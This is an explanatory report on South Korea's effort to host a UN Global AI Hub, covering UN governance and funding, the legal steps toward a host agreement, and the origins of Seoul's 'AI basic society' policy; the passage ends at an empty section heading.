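# South Korea's bid to host a UN AI hub

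## How UN agencies, host countries and the Korean government work

South Korea is bidding to host the Global AI Hub, a planned campus where staff from several UN agencies would work on artificial intelligence projects with Korean ministries, companies and researchers. By early December 2026, nine UN agencies and five development banks had joined the government in a public statement on the hub. The government aimed to open it in 2027 but had not yet picked a city. Incheon, one of the cities competing to host it, expected a call for sites in December and a decision around February, according to 김 (2026), in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*.

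### Kinds of UN body and who governs them

The UN is a group of organizations rather than a single employer with branches. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025) gives the official definition of the "United Nations system", which includes the United Nations proper, the specialized agencies and the related organizations. The hub's partners come from all three groups, and people commonly call all of them "UN agencies".

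Funds and programmes are part of the United Nations itself. They include the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the World Food Programme (WFP), both partners in the hub, as well as UNICEF and the UN Environment Programme. They report every year to the General Assembly, where all member states have a vote, and UNDP and WFP also answer to smaller executive boards of governments. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, is another partner in the hub. The UN lists it separately from the funds and programmes, but it also reports to the Assembly.

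A specialized agency is a separate international organization that governments created through its own treaty. Examples include the International Labour Organization (ILO), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). According to *The UN System Organizations*, a guide on the UN's procurement portal, UNGM, each specialized agency has its own legislative and executive bodies, secretariat and budget. WHO's member states, for instance, direct it through the World Health Assembly. ITU began as the International Telegraph Union in 1865, eighty years before the UN was founded.

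Related organizations look much like specialized agencies, but their cooperation agreements with the UN are not based on Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter, which define a specialized agency. The hub's partner in this group is the International Organization for Migration (IOM), which has 175 member states and, by its own account, joined the UN system in September 2016.

The development banks have looser ties to the UN. The World Bank is formally a specialized agency, though a very independent one. Regional banks such as the Asian Development Bank, which is also taking part in the hub, are not formally part of the UN system.

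### Why the Secretary-General cannot simply assign staff to Korea

The Secretary-General runs the UN Secretariat and chairs the Chief Executives Board (CEB), where the heads of all these organizations meet, but he has no authority over them as chair. Article 63 of the UN Charter gives the job of coordinating the specialized agencies to the Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 governments, which may act only "through consultation with and recommendations to" them. In its record of how its organs have applied the article, the United Nations calls the General Assembly, which is also made up of governments, the highest authority on coordination and policy in the system.

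The agreements that tie each agency to the UN are just as loose. UN CEB's *The Constitutional Background* reproduces clauses from the ILO's agreement as typical of most. The two sides promise to cooperate in exchanging personnel "when desirable", with provision for the seniority and pension rights of those who move. They also promise to consult about budgets, and about common services and facilities so far as these prove practical and appropriate. The World Bank's agreement commits it to little more than talking to the UN "from time to time" about administrative matters. So an agency may send ten data specialists to Korea, within the limits its governing body sets, but UN headquarters cannot force an unwilling agency to do the same.

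The Secretary-General has more freedom to act within the United Nations proper, but his power is limited because member states control the mandates, the formal instructions to UN bodies. The *Mandate implementation review* found that nearly half of the active mandates cited in the Secretariat's budgets assign a task to a particular body. This makes it awkward to move the work elsewhere.

António Guterres ran into these limits with UN80, the reform programme he launched in March 2025. In his preface to the United Nations' *Shifting Paradigms* (2025), he told governments that he had the authority to carry out several of the measures himself, but not most of them. He proposed "joint knowledge hubs", with science, technology and innovation among the provisional subjects. The hubs would start within the Secretariat, create no new institution, and be open to other UN bodies. A more forceful proposal,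 to close the joint HIV programme UNAIDS by the end of 2026, met resistance. UNAIDS responded that member states and governing bodies would decide how the reforms went ahead, according to Devex's *How much power does the UN secretary-general have to reform the body?* In May 2026, UN Geneva (2026) still described changes to the UN's structure as decisions for member states.

The UN cannot award the hub to South Korea in a single decision, so Seoul has to persuade each agency separately. An agency head who signs a letter still needs a budget and a mandate from the governments that oversee the agency.

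### Assessed and voluntary money

Assessed contributions are membership dues, which every member must pay on a scale that a governing body approves. Voluntary contributions are what governments and other donors choose to give. They are either core money, which the organization may spend as it sees fit, or earmarked money, which the donor ties to a purpose. UN CEB (2024) also lists revenue from other activities as a fourth stream. Funds and programmes depend on voluntary contributions. Specialized agencies receive both assessed and voluntary contributions, and anything a member pays beyond its dues counts as voluntary.

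Most funding for the UN's development work is earmarked. Contributions for what the UN calls operational activities for development came to $45.6 billion in 2023, of which only 18.8 per cent was core funding (United Nations, 2025). The remaining money, roughly $37 billion, came with conditions. Income across the UN system fell for the second year in a row in 2024, to $68.3 billion, Devex reported.

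A host government that pays for offices, computing or staff posts would normally do so through earmarked voluntary contributions. This lets an agency take on the work without asking its other members for higher dues, but the posts last only as long as the host keeps paying. In South Korea, that depends on the National Assembly continuing to approve the funds.

### From letter of intent to host country agreement

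Projects like this usually go through a series of documents, starting with vague ones and ending with binding ones. Not every project uses all of them, and a document's wording matters more than its title.

| Document | What it usually contains | What it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | A signed wish to cooperate, perhaps with themes and next steps | Nobody has to create or fund anything |
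| Joint statement | A public declaration of shared aims | Nothing in law, though a partner who walks away pays a political price |
| Memorandum of understanding | Who does what, for how long, through which contacts | Depends on the text; many leave money and legal status to a later agreement |
| Host country agreement | Legal status, immunities, premises, the host's obligations | The state and the organization, under international law |
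| Ratification | The state's final consent, after any approval it needs at home | Commits the state to a treaty that requires this step |

South Korea has reached the second row. It signed a letter of intent with six agencies (ILO, ITU, WHO, UNDP, WFP and IOM) in March 2026 and issued the joint statement with the larger group in May. Breeze in Busan's *South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), an analysis in a regional outlet, points out that the letter leaves open the legal status of whatever comes to Korea, the privileges and immunities of its staff, its financing, and how much control it could have over its own affairs.

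Those are the subjects of a host country agreement, or "headquarters agreement" when an organization puts its main seat in the country. The agreement includes immunities because an international body needs some protection from the host state's courts, taxes and police. Without it, the state could put pressure on work that belongs to all the members. South Korean officials have some relevant experience, having agreed such terms for the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries and has its headquarters in Songdo, a district of Incheon. But the hub involves many institutions rather than one, each with its own lawyers and governing body.

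Article 60 of the South Korean constitution gives the National Assembly the right to consent to the ratification of several classes of treaty, including those on important international organizations and those that place a heavy financial burden on the state. Whether the article would cover an agreement on the hub would depend on the agreement's terms.

Announcements and press coverage can make the hub sound more established than it is. ITU's *Launch of the Global AI Hub* (2026) is a notice of an event in Seoul on 21 May, which ITU's Secretary-General joined with the Korean prime minister. Yet on 19 October the Korean science minister told officials from some 50 countries that the hub would launch "soon" (박, 2026, *배경훈 "글로벌AI 허브 곧 출범"...50개국 앞에서 국제협력 구상 제시*). The May event launched a vision for the hub, which did not yet have a building, staff or legal status.

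### What the UN already does on AI

The General Assembly has already created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess research on what the technology can do and what risks it carries. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss international cooperation with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly established the Dialogue by a resolution of 26 August 2025, and its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will use the Panel's annual report as one of its inputs, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

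On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly named Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's ambassador to the UN, and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs of that session. The two lead the preparations, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The post gives Seoul visibility in UN discussions of AI, but it does not directly advance the hub because the co-chairs have no say over where agencies place their staff.

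AI for Good is the older and larger operation. ITU runs it from Geneva with more than 50 UN partners, and it is best known for its summit. According to ITU's 2026 briefing on AI for Good, more than 11,000 people from at least 169 countries attended the 2025 summit, and 79 per cent of participants were from developed countries. Much of the programme's other work is on standards, including a database of over 870 AI standards and technical documents and an inter-agency working group on AI led by ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency. The programme also maintains the UN AI Resource Hub, an online portal that lists more than 785 AI activities by 55 UN entities and is separate from the Korean project.

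These bodies deal mainly with assessment, debate and standards, although AI for Good also runs training, start-up competitions and machine-learning contests that have produced over 200 open-source solutions. Breeze in Busan argues that the opening for South Korea lies in applied work: training, demonstration projects and programmes that several agencies carry out together. That seems a fair account of what is missing. The long list in the portal suggests that the agencies already have plenty of AI projects. A campus would differ from a portal or an annual summit by having resident staff from many agencies, provided the agencies do send people.

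### Who does what in Seoul

Authority is far more concentrated on the Korean side. The president, Lee Jae-myung, is head of both the state and the executive, and sets the direction. A presidential committee on AI strategy laid out the three pillars of his government's AI policy in September 2025, then developed them into a plan for 2026 to 2028, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). Two pillars are domestic and aim to build an AI industry and spread AI through the economy and government. The other is to contribute to a "global AI basic society". At home, "AI basic society" means that everyone should have access to AI and share its benefits, and the hub is an attempt to extend that idea abroad.

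The prime minister ranks below the president and coordinates the ministries. In March 2026, Prime Minister Kim Min-seok used that position to convene a task force on the hub, which put several ministries under one chair. No official could do the same with the UN agencies Korea is negotiating with.

Two offices close to the president supplied much of the strategy. Kim Woo-chang, the presidential secretary for AI policy, proposed gathering the AI functions of international organizations in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026). Oh Hyun-joo, third deputy director of the National Security Office, which advises the president on foreign and security policy, brought experience negotiating with international organizations. The article relies heavily on officials and ruling-party figures who had a stake in the story, so its account of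 who deserves credit calls for some caution, though the roles it describes seem plausible.

The foreign ministry handles treaties and arranged meetings with the agencies through its diplomatic network. The Ministry of Science and ICT holds the AI portfolio and signed the March letter. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, is also a deputy prime minister. The science ministry leads the choice of site with the National Information Society Agency, a public body for digital policy. Parliament provided 500 million won for choosing the site in a supplementary budget in April (박, 2026, *'글로벌 AI 허브' 입지 선정 시동…전국 지자체 유치 경쟁 본격화*). That is far less than the cost of running a campus.

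Two men with nearly identical names are involved in the project. Cha Ji-ho, a National Assembly member for the ruling Democratic Party, used contacts from his time teaching at the University of Manchester and working with Doctors Without Borders to press South Korea's case with senior UN officials. He and Kim Woo-chang were also coordinators of the prime minister's task force. Cha Ji-hoon is the ambassador in New York and co-chair of the 2027 Dialogue.

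## How the plan arose in Seoul, 2024 to February 2026

### A party committee in November 2024

The plan began in 2024, when Lee Jae-myung asked Cha Ji-ho to come up with a strategy for AI. At the time, Lee led the Democratic Party, the main opposition to President Yoon Suk Yeol. Cha, a doctor, had entered the National Assembly that year after teaching future strategy at KAIST, a leading science and technology university. According to a profile by AMCHAM Korea, the American business chamber, his interest in humanitarian medicine began at Hanawon, a resettlement centre where he cared for North Korean defectors. The profile also mentions experience with WHO.

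Asia Business Daily reported in May 2026 that Lee's request led to a Future Governance Committee in November 2024. Cha and Kim Woo-chang, then also a professor at KAIST, took part and together drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. The Democratic Party had a majority in parliament at the time, but it was not yet the ruling party, as the newspaper calls it. It came to power in June 2025, when Lee won the presidential election that followed Yoon's removal from office.

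At the time, the committee presented its purpose as broader. It launched on 27 November 2024, with Lee as chair and Cha as general secretary, according to Asia Business Daily's *After Acquittal in First Trial on Perjury Coaching Charges on the 25th*. The other members included Courtland Robinson, a demographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Kim Rok-ho, who had headed a science department at WHO. Its remit covered climate change as well as AI, and Lee and Cha also talked about the danger of a third world war. Lee warned that if the country failed to prepare, the benefits of technology would "concentrate in the hands of a few". The article mentions neither Kim Woo-chang nor a plan for the UN.

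The claim that the hub goes back to 2024 rests on what officials and party figures with a stake in it said eighteen months later. It is still quite believable, because Cha and Kim worked at the same university and at least two committee members knew WHO. It is harder to say how closely the 2026 proposal followed their draft.

Cha was also secretary of a second party group, a task force on AI that started the same month. In February 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek led to calls for a national strategy, the party expanded it into an "AI Powerhouse Committee" chaired by Lee, as reported in Asia Business Daily's *Democratic Party Supreme Council Meeting on the 14th* (2025). This group focused on industrial strength. Lee was calling for a national data centre with more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and for the training of 100,000 specialists. The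 later case for the hub drew on both lines of thought, treating AI as a question of who benefits and as an industry in which Korea should lead.

### From basic income to "AI basic society"

"AI basic society" is a recent addition to a much older programme. Lee has argued for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, since he was mayor of Seongnam, a city near Seoul, according to Financial News' *Lee pushes ahead with basic income plan* (2026). By February 2023 he had expanded this into a "basic society". He told a party committee on the subject that selective support was insufficient and that the national community should take responsibility for everyone's life, according to Oh's *Anchored Lee Jae-myung's 'Basic Society'... Lee "The State Guarantees Fundamental Life"*.

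Lee brought AI into the programme as a reason for it. The version he presented as a presidential candidate in May 2025 ranged from income security at each stage of life to housing and access to AI. He argued that existing welfare assumes everyone can work and helps only those who fall through the cracks. That approach has clear limits once AI and robots lead production, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung Unveils Vision for Basic Society*.

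Lee also expected AI to pay for a basic society. In March 2025 he told a group of AI experts that such a society needs financial capacity and that he believed "AI will open that path". He gave the example of a Korean equivalent of the American chip company Nvidia, with the public owning 30 per cent of the shares, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae-myung "If a company like Nvidia emerges"*.

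Lee nearly dropped the word "basic" during his 2025 campaign. His pledge booklet left out Basic Society, Basic Income and Basic Finance, although it still promised to guarantee the basic lives of all citizens, according to a comparison with his previous booklet in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Jae Myung Shifts Focus from "Basic" Series to AI* (2025). AI and growth became more prominent. One of his best-known pledges was "AI for Everyone", a free AI service for all citizens, which Financial News (2025) described as a project that his transition team would carry out. The phrase "AI basic society" combines the two themes, and it may have been easier to defend than basic income because it promises people access to a technology rather than cash.

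The phrase became official policy in September 2025. An overview of government AI programmes by Kim Don-jeong, a professor at Korea University, lists it as number 23 of the new government's 123 national policy tasks, assigned to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The same task includes a "global AI initiative", work on AI ethics and safety, and digital security. The domestic welfare goal and the international campaign were therefore part of the same task, under the same ministry, from the start.

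The wider basic society programme has its own presidential commission, whose 43 members include the heads of 16 central government agencies. It held its inaugural meeting in April 2026. A framework bill on the basic society would guarantee care, housing and healthcare, and includes measures to narrow the gap in access to AI, according to Asia Business Daily's *Serving as the Focal Point for a Basic Society*.

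### A finance minister asks for a UN headquarters

On 29 September 2025, Koo Yun-cheol, deputy prime minister for the economy and finance minister, told a symposium in Seoul that South Korea had ample potential to attract "the United Nations (UN) AI headquarters".

His reasons were mainly industrial, according to Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025). He said the United States had strong language models but no manufacturing base, while Korea had world-class factories. He argued that combining American software with Korean hardware would benefit both countries and make Korea a natural centre for "physical AI", AI that acts through machines such as robots and cars. Koo expected the economy to grow by only about 0.9 per cent that year. He promised more than 10 trillion won in the next budget for AI in robots, vehicles, home appliances, drones and factories.

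He also argued that humanoid robots and self-driving vehicles could kill people or destroy property if someone misused them, so governments would need a registration system or some other form of control. He said discussions had begun at the UN and that Korea could play a central role.

Koo's speech explains why a finance minister would want a UN body in Korea, but the agencies' reasons for coming are less clear. The UN had no AI headquarters that needed a site, and a country's strength in robots is of limited interest to an agency that works on vaccines or school meals. An alliance of existing agencies, as in the plan attributed to Cha and Kim, suited the way the UN works better, as did the language of "AI basic society", which Lee took to an international audience a month later.

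### The Gyeongju summit and the turn to the UN

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 member economies, which make voluntary commitments by consensus. South Korea chaired it in 2025 and hosted the leaders' meeting in the southeastern city of Gyeongju on 31 October and 1 November. On the second day, Lee declared that South Korea would bring about a "Global AI Basic Society" in which "all of humanity can equally benefit from technological advancement", according to Financial News' *President Lee* (2025).

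The leaders endorsed an APEC AI Initiative alongside their main declaration. APEC (2025) says the initiative is meant to help members through the transition to AI and build skills "at all levels". It runs from 2026 to 2030 and was the forum's first agreement on AI cooperation (Asia Business Daily, *Significance of Presenting a Comprehensive Direction for Cooperation on Global Economic Issues*).

The important result for the later UN bid was an agreement to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center in Korea. Asia Business Daily calls the center the first international AI body in the country. An APEC official quoted by the newspaper said some members had opposed the idea, and credited Oh Hyun-joo of the National Security Office with rescuing it in all-night negotiations.

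Officials in the president's office then asked why they should stop at APEC, and Kim Woo-chang, who by then worked there, proposed seeking other organizations' AI functions too. The newspaper does not date the proposal, but places it between the summit and the creation of the prime minister's task force in March 2026.

This account calls Gyeongju the "direct catalyst", which seems right if it means that the summit prompted the bid, not that the idea began there. Koo had talked about a UN headquarters a month before the summit, and Kim had reportedly been working on a UN alliance since 2024. After Gyeongju, the South Korean government now had evidence that other governments would accept an international AI body in South Korea, and it had officials who had just negotiated one.

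The APEC precedent was limited, though, because Korea held the chair there and needed members to accept just one text at one meeting. It would have no comparable position at the UN.

### The AI Basic Act

By the time the task force met, Korea also had a general law on AI. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, before Lee became president, and it took effect in January 2026. It merges 19 bills, according to a summary in the OECD's database of AI policies. The law promotes the industry by supporting research, data infrastructure, industrial clusters and small companies. It also imposes duties of transparency, safety and accountability on companies that deal in generative AI and high-risk systems, and provides for a national AI committee, an AI safety institute and a national master plan.

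The law helps Korea's case as a host because Seoul can point to rules already in force, while many governments have only principles. An agency testing a diagnostic tool with a Korean hospital, for example, would have a partner with defined legal duties. An official in Cha's office told Asia Business Daily that Korea had won recognition as a place where countries could share data safely without depending on the United States or China, and a domestic AI law makes that easier to argue.

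This advantage is fairly modest. The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law earlier, and Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee holds civil society meeting on AI Basic Society* notes that the Korean government planned a guidance period of at least a year before imposing fines. If a host country agreement gave the agencies the usual immunities, the Act would also apply more directly to their Korean partners than to the agencies themselves.

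The Act barely covers the rights of people affected by AI decisions. To fill that gap, Cha and eleven other lawmakers introduced an AI Basic Society bill on 2 September 2026. It would give every citizen the right to access basic AI services, to have AI decisions explained and reviewed, and to obtain redress for harm. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and order corrections. ZDNet Korea reported that the sponsors see the bill as a special law on public services and rights, alongside the Basic Act's rules on industry, technology and safety.

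### The AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028

The master plan, called the AI Action Plan, came out in February 2026. Members of the presidential committee on AI strategy had held about a hundred meetings in three months to produce a draft, which they presented to 330 companies and organizations at the end of December. The plan's overall goal is to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers (Money Today, 2026).

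The plan has three policy axes and twelve strategic areas. "AX", a common abbreviation in Korean policy, stands for AI transformation.

| Policy axis | Strategic areas |
|---|---|
| An ecosystem for AI innovation | Computing and data infrastructure (the "AI highway"); next-generation technology; skilled people; AI models; regulatory reform |
| AI transformation across the country | Industry AX; public sector AX; regional AX; culture; defence |
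| Contribution to a global AI basic society | AI basic society; global AI initiative |

These areas contain 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, each with a responsible ministry and a deadline. Of the recommendations, 266 are due by the end of 2026. The science ministry is responsible for 121 recommendations, while the foreign ministry is not among the ten bodies with the most, which suggests that the plan was mainly about technology and only partly about diplomacy.

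AI basic society accounts for 16 of the tasks, and many of the measures under it are quite specific:

- In welfare, people currently have to apply for most benefits. The welfare ministry was to send parliament amendments to five laws by autumn 2026 so that officials could tell people about benefits, or provide them, before anyone applied.
- In medicine, doctors in areas with too few staff are to get remote consultations with colleagues elsewhere. Trials of AI that predicts emergencies and sorts patients by urgency are due to finish by the end of 2028.
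- In employment, the labour ministry is to write ethical guidelines for AI at work and build up income support and retraining for people whose jobs disappear.
- Public "AI laboratories for everyone" are to offer simple development tools, computing power and data. Five sites were due to open on a trial basis by the end of 2026, and the target is to solve 1,000 social problems by 2030.

Other tasks cover financial fraud, deepfakes, and AI education from primary school to old age. Health and work are also the fields of WHO and the ILO, two of the agencies that signed the letter of intent, so Korean officials had a concrete domestic programme to discuss with them.

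In the same chapter, 국가인공지능전략위원회 moves from social policy to foreign policy. It calls for an "inclusive AI" model that would also work in other countries and so secure "global leadership" for Korea. The science and foreign ministries are to plan a Global Alliance for AI Basic Society by early 2027, collecting Korean examples and building a network of foreign partners. The committee calls this a "strategic diplomatic task" aimed particularly at developing countries, which it describes as wanting economic growth from AI without giving up democracy.

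Under the chapter on the global AI initiative, diplomats were to promote good examples of a global AI basic society at the UN, APEC, the G20 and other forums. Korea would pursue joint research and business ventures with the United States, the EU and similar partners. It would also run projects with Southeast Asia and other developing regions on problems such as climate, disasters, health and ageing. The science ministry was to draw up plans by mid-2026 for the Asia-Pacific AI Center and a special AI zone, with help on visas, office space, computing and regulation.

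The plan has commercial aims throughout. The industry ministry is to use the APEC initiative to help Korean AI companies expand abroad and win "the initiative" in the global market, including through closer ties with countries whose digital infrastructure is weak. The social aims may still be sincere, since donor countries often mix the two. But a UN agency might reasonably ask whether it would be choosing the best tool for a clinic in Laos or promoting a Korean product.

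None of the three tasks in this chapter mentions a hub for UN agencies. The prime minister convened a task force on such a hub only a few weeks after the plan came out. Kim's proposal may have come too late to be included, or officials may have preferred to sound out the agencies before publishing anything. The hub started as a project of the president's office and the prime minister, and was not on the plan's list of deadlines.

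### Objections to AI basic society

Critics have long attacked the cost of the wider programme. Asia Business Daily's *"Populism" vs. "K-Nvidia Funding"... Debate Over Basic Society* recounts how critics called it populist during the 2025 election, while Lee hoped to fund it from a Korean Nvidia. Lee argues that the state can afford more if AI makes the economy much more productive. The argument is coherent, but it depends on Korea producing a company like Nvidia and on the public getting a large stake in it. Until then, the money has to come from ordinary taxes and borrowing.

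A separate debate is growing over the free "AI for Everyone" service, according to Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper. Kim reported that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told a cabinet meeting the service should launch in November or December and would be free through 2028. An obvious question is why the state should pay for something that private companies already offer, often at no charge.

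Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of policy, explained the government's reasoning in a July 2026 Facebook post, which the Electronic Times reported. He argued that the market would stall if left to itself because no company wants to move first. The state should therefore take on the early risk, open up public data and bring AI agents into public services, then withdraw once the market could sustain itself. He also argued, on security grounds, that a country that relies on others for the whole foundation of its AI is helpless if the supplier cuts it off, raises the price or changes policy.

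The security argument is the stronger of the two, given how few countries make the leading models. The promise to withdraw is harder to reconcile with the idea of a basic society. If access to AI is something the state guarantees to everyone, like healthcare, the state cannot withdraw just because the market is working, because markets do not usually serve people who cannot pay.

After the draft plan came out, the committee's social subcommittee met civic groups including People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the Digital Justice Network. Participants warned that unequal access to AI could deepen social inequality and said the government needed to push its policies harder, Digital Today reported. The final plan guarantees people outside government a place in the body that will oversee AI basic society, and provides for a public forum whose proposals can lead to pilot projects.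 The effect of both measures will depend on how often ministries take the advice.

A more basic problem is that the idea of an AI basic society is unfinished. In June 2026 the AI strategy committee and the commission on basic society held a joint workshop for about 40 members and officials. Yoo Jae-yeon, who heads the strategy committee's social subcommittee, called AI basic society a new social model that goes beyond welfare. Geum Min, who chairs the commission's expert committee on AI, said the concept still needed refining around safe AI, access for all and profit sharing. The science ministry promised a full implementation plan by the end of the year, according to *"AI 혜택 모두 누려야"…정부, 'AI 기본사회' 논의 자리 마련* (김, 2026).

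That workshop took place less than three weeks after the government launched its vision for the hub in Seoul. The government was offering other countries a model that its own advisers were still defining. Some agencies may welcome the chance to help shape it, but they have few results to examine yet. Under the Action Plan, the nationwide services central to AI basic society are not due to start until early 2030, about three years after the hub is supposed to open.

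## Why UN agencies were open to a Korean offer

Six UN agencies signed on to the hub in March 2026, when it had no site, no operating budget and no settled design. The fullest explanation of why comes from Korean officials and ruling-party figures quoted in a May article on the bid in The Asia Business Daily (2026). They said the agencies had lost American funding and had no AI experts, and so welcomed a country that came with a plan. Some parts of this account are better supported than others.

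### Agencies short of money

The UN system was under financial pressure, with its income already falling before Donald Trump returned to the White House. In January 2025 Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO, one of the six signatories, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The United States also withheld payments to the UN itself. South Korean lawmaker Seo Mi-hwa of the Democratic Party criticized Trump over the unpaid money in a video she filmed while attending a UN conference (Chae, 2026, *Democratic Party lawmaker criticizes Trump over unpaid UN dues*).

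On 24 February 2026, two weeks before the prime minister convened the task force on the hub, Ambassador Cha Ji-hoon addressed the Fifth Committee, where governments negotiate the UN's budget. Cha said multilateralism faced "unprecedented challenges on many fronts", and the first of three points in the speech was that the UN should make efficiency part of its culture (Cha 2026, *제80차 총회 5위원회 1차 속개회의 (2.24.) 발언문 (차지훈 대사)*). In March, the prime minister's office presented the hub as a way for agencies to share AI infrastructure and run joint projects, according to MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026). The hub fits Cha's argument because sharing should in principle cost less than having each agency buy its own infrastructure.

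A shortage of money gives an agency reason to consider any donor's offer, though, so it does not explain why one would choose South Korea. It can also make a new campus in Asia hard to staff, because an agency that is cutting posts at headquarters has few people to spare unless the host pays for them.

The agencies already knew South Korea as a donor, and its relationship with the ILO is the best documented. Their partnership programme began in 2004 with $500,000 and had grown to more than $10 million for 2024 to 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *Republic of Korea scales up support to the International Labour Organization*. In June 2026 the labour ministry announced another 16.6 billion won over three years (Lee, 2026, *South Korea and ILO Strengthen Cooperation for 'Decent Work' in Developing Nations*). That is also a little over $10 million, so the ILO's support for the hub has not so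 far coincided with a large rise in this funding.

The ILO's director-general, Gilbert Houngbo, came close to linking the two subjects when he met President Lee on 22 May. Houngbo said the ILO was ready to take an active part in the hub, then thanked Korea for its contributions, which rank among the organization's ten largest. Lee replied that he hoped the ILO would make good use of talented Koreans. It is fairly ordinary for an agency and a donor to discuss money, jobs for the donor's nationals and a new project in one conversation. This account of the meeting comes from a written briefing by the president's spokesperson, reproduced in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Tells ILO Director-General*.

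UNDP has a similar but smaller tie. It already runs the UNDP Seoul Policy Centre on Korea University's campus, and the centre's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) acknowledges that the Korean foreign ministry paid for the report's production.

No agency head appears to have said publicly that a budget shortfall was a reason to join the hub, and few would want to, so the evidence that money was a motive is circumstantial. Financial need is a good explanation of why the agencies agreed to meetings, but a weaker explanation of why they signed.

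### Did the agencies have AI experts?

The Asia Business Daily wrote that the agencies could not make their own plans because there were "no AI experts within each organization", but this is not literally true.

Keyzom Ngodup Massally, UNDP's global head of digital and AI programmes, also directs the AI Hub for Sustainable Development in Rome, which UNDP leads with the Italian government. A South Korean provincial governor has visited the hub, according to UNDP's *South Korea Governor of Chungcheongnam-do Province visits the AI Hub*. In June 2025, UNDP and BMZ, the German development ministry, launched the Hamburg AI Declaration on using AI responsibly for development. Their *Implementation Snapshot* (2026) reported that the declaration's endorsers were training people in AI skills, widening access to technology in local languages, and using AI in health, farming and justice. UNDP and BMZ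 clearly had a plan, but their account of the results deserves some caution because they were assessing their own project.

One of IOM's working products, WakaWell, gives young Africans verified, country-specific information about safe migration before they decide whether to move. IOM groups its AI tools under three priorities: serving migrants and governments; improving its own analysis, fundraising and crisis response; and relieving staff of repetitive work. It links these priorities to its strategic plan for 2024 to 2028 and requires a human to stay involved in every consequential decision.

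ITU already had AI for Good. In December 2025, it and two other standards bodies, ISO and IEC, issued a joint statement on AI standards at a summit where more than 300 people from 65 countries were expected, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The summit was in Seoul, so Korean officials had seen ITU's AI work firsthand three months before the letter of intent. WFP also had an AI strategy, which covered logistics and food security, as Breeze in Busan noted in March.

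It is easier to defend a weaker version of the officials' claim, that an agency can employ a capable head of AI and still lack the engineers and computing power to build or test its own models. The UN's online portal lists an average of about 14 AI activities per body, and many are probably small. The officials quoted in the May article also blamed the lack of attention to AI on "internal competition" among UN bodies. That is believable, because the agencies have separate budgets and donors, which gives them reasons to start their own projects instead of joining someone else's.

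Even so, the UN already had an inter-agency working group on AI and the UN International Computing Centre, which supplies shared computing services to UN bodies. A report on how the Korean city of Gwangju could win the hub proposed attracting that centre as well, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju Should Leap Forward as a Hub for International Cooperation*. The agencies still had no common place where their specialists could build things together, and the Korean plan addressed this gap.

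Under the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily, the UN would first build a joint AI platform with its own specialists, and each agency would then apply AI to its own work. Agencies may have found the proposal easier to accept from a government than from within the UN, because none of them had to follow a rival's lead.

### Chips, companies and a claim of independence

Korean officials say the plan mattered more than the money they offered, which they describe as relatively small. Korea also had a lot else to offer, starting with hardware. Samsung and SK hynix make much of the memory that AI processors need. Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of policy, has described semiconductors, data centres and physical AI as the "three industrial pillars of the AI era". According to Herald Business' *Korea can become a hub for the entire AI supply chain*, he argued that a country gains a strategic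 position only by connecting all three, because one with only chips just sells parts.

South Korea also has plenty of money for AI. On 2 December 2026 the National Assembly passed a 2027 budget with a record 9.4 trillion won for AI, according to 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. A hub for a few hundred people would need a very small part of that sum, so Seoul can clearly afford one. The question for the agencies is whether it will commit the money, and for how long.

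Computing power is hard for Korea to offer. The national AI data centre in Gwangju has more than 2,500 advanced GPUs, but companies, universities and research institutes already use them. Breeze in Busan points out that opening part of Korea's AI infrastructure to international organizations is a separate task from building it for Korea. Opening it needs rules on access and security that the agencies' lawyers would accept. A UN body handling refugees' records, for instance, could hardly put them on a government's servers without such rules.

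An official in Cha Ji-ho's office claimed that data in Korea is safe from dependence on the United States or China. This is partly true. South Korea is one of the few countries with large chip makers, cloud companies and language models of its own, so an agency could keep its data there and process it with a locally built model.

Other Korean officials have been less confident about independence. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, had relied on American software in his case for a UN AI headquarters. In June 2026, the United States placed an export control on Mythos 5, a leading model from the American company Anthropic. South Korea's new AI policy chief warned in August that unequal access to such models could create gaps between countries' capabilities, and said South Korea must keep the ability to make its own. The government was funding a project to build them, but critics questioned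 whether its models could compete with the world's best, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026).

An agency's choice therefore depends on what it needs the technology for. A Korean model may be good enough to translate health leaflets or forecast demand for food aid. If the agency wants the strongest system available, it will probably still need an American company, and the US government may have a say in whether it gets access.

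### A public purpose, with business attached

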